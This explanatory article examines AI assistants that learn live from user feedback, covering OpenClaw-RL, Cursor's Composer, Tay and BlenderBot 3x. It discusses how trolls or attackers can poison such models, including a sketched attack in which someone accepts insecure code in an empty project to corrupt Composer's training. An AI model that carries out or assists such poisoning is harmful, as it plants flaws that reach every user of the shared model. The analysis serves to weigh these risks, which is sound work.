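*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much closer to online learning. It works with OpenClaw, an AI assistant that carries out tasks on people's own computers. As people use the assistant, it sends their conversations to a server, where a second model judges each reply by what happened next. This model rates the reply as good, bad or neutral several times, and the system uses the majority rating. If the user's answer contains a correction, the second model also turns that correction into a short hint. Training then uses both the rating and the hint.

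In the main experiment, the server trained the assistant after every 16 examples while keeping it available to users. The paper describes no step for testing the new weights before people use them.

The assistant learned from three simulated users. A student wanted homework without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the assistant's first response to suit a user three times in a row. They compared their system with Mem0 and Cognee, which give the assistant information from past sessions instead of changing its weights.

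| Method | Average sessions, one model shared by all three users | Average sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was no faster than saving notes when each user had a separate model. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because what one user taught it also helped the others. Wang and colleagues point out that saved notes, unlike changes to the weights, take up space in the context every time the assistant answers.

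If users shared a model, anything a troll taught it would also affect the others, but the experiment had no trolls. All three users wanted harmless things, complained sincerely and never tried to teach the assistant anything false. The results show that live updating can work quickly with a few cooperative people, but they don't show that it would be safe on a public website.

### The case for live learning, and the case against

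The main argument for live learning is that a fixed model keeps repeating its mistakes. If a thousand people correct the same error today, the next person to ask will still get the wrong answer. Persistent memory helps only the people who made the correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the loss of the information in such corrections "a significant missed opportunity". Jin and colleagues believe that a continually updated model would improve much more than their own models did on fixed data, though they haven't tested this.

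Jackson and colleagues add that developers can simulate a computer quite accurately but not the person using it. A model trained with simulated users may learn habits that real programmers dislike, and learning from real users avoids this problem.

Cursor's results support learning from real users, and its short update cycle keeps the data fresh, but neither benefit requires updating the model within seconds. None of these studies compared immediate updates with updates a few hours later on a public service. Immediate updates might help with breaking news or a fault that suddenly affects everyone, although a developer can often handle either by changing the model's context.

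Trolls are part of the case against live learning. Hilel and colleagues showed that one user's ratings can be enough to spread false information to everyone. Meta's researchers also had to filter out harmful or contradictory feedback from people who weren't necessarily attackers. Developers need some time to filter feedback and check the result, though it doesn't have to take weeks.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) is more encouraging. It proves that, for its own training method, a small number of hostile users are unlikely to change the final model. With the other settings fixed, the number needed to have a significant effect in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. A service with 100 times as many users would take about 10 times as many attackers to corrupt. This is better than the nearly constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found for ordinary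 training, but the share of users needed for an attack would still be only a tenth as large. The proof doesn't apply to the methods used for Composer or OpenClaw-RL.

### Tay, BlenderBot 3x and Composer

Composer learns much faster than BlenderBot 3x did, and Cursor has disclosed far more about how it learns than Microsoft did about Tay.

| | Tay (2016) | BlenderBot 3x (2023) | Composer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
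| What it learned from | Public data and lines written by staff; how much it learned from users' messages is unknown | The bot's past replies, labelled good or bad | What happened to its edits, and how users responded |
| Who supplied it | People whose posts Microsoft had collected, staff, and possibly Twitter users | Website visitors, with paid crowdworkers providing many of the labels | People using Cursor to write code |
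| Delay before an update | Never disclosed | About 10 months from the website's launch to publication of the new version | About five hours |
| Testing before release | Stress tests before launch; any checks on later changes are unknown | Automatic tests and crowdworkers' judgements, followed by a trial on the public website | Automated tests, including CursorBench |
| Ability to roll back | Microsoft could shut Tay down; whether it could restore an earlier version is unknown | Meta still had BlenderBot 3 and ran both versions | Each cycle produces a separate version, so Cursor could restore an older one, though it hasn't described doing so |

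Testing can be good or bad on either schedule, but speed affects how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices and how easily an attacker can experiment. Someone trying to corrupt Composer could see the effect of an attempt the same day and adjust the next one, whereas a visitor to Meta's website would have had to wait months.

### Why accepted code is harder to corrupt

On Twitter, a troll could get what they wanted from Tay with a single message, and other people would see the result at once. A programmer who accepts bad code from Cursor mainly harms their own project. If the code doesn't run, they will usually remove it, which gives Cursor evidence that the edit was poor. Because code has to work with the rest of a program, users have a practical reason to judge it honestly, which they lack when rating a joke or a political opinion.

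This protection depends on people caring about the project. An attacker could create an empty project, ask for insecure code and keep whatever the model wrote. This might look like the behavior of a satisfied customer. The attacker's data would be mixed with billions of tokens from other people, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that even a small share of the data could do harm. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any limit on how much one account can contribute.

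Honest programmers can also teach a model to write insecure code, because such code often works. Someone may keep a program that stores passwords badly and never learn of the flaw. Hilel and colleagues used a simulated attacker to teach a small model an insecure setting, but ordinary users could do the same by accident. If many people accept the same kind of flaw, limiting each person's influence won't help, and Cursor would have to find the flaw with its own security tests.

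Cursor's plans could weaken the protection further. The company wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations, where each employee would supply a much larger share of the feedback it learns from. It also expects models to work for hours before anyone checks the result. Jackson and colleagues think people will then give fewer but clearer signals, since they will be judging finished work. But someone who returns to hundreds of changed lines may approve them without reading them all.
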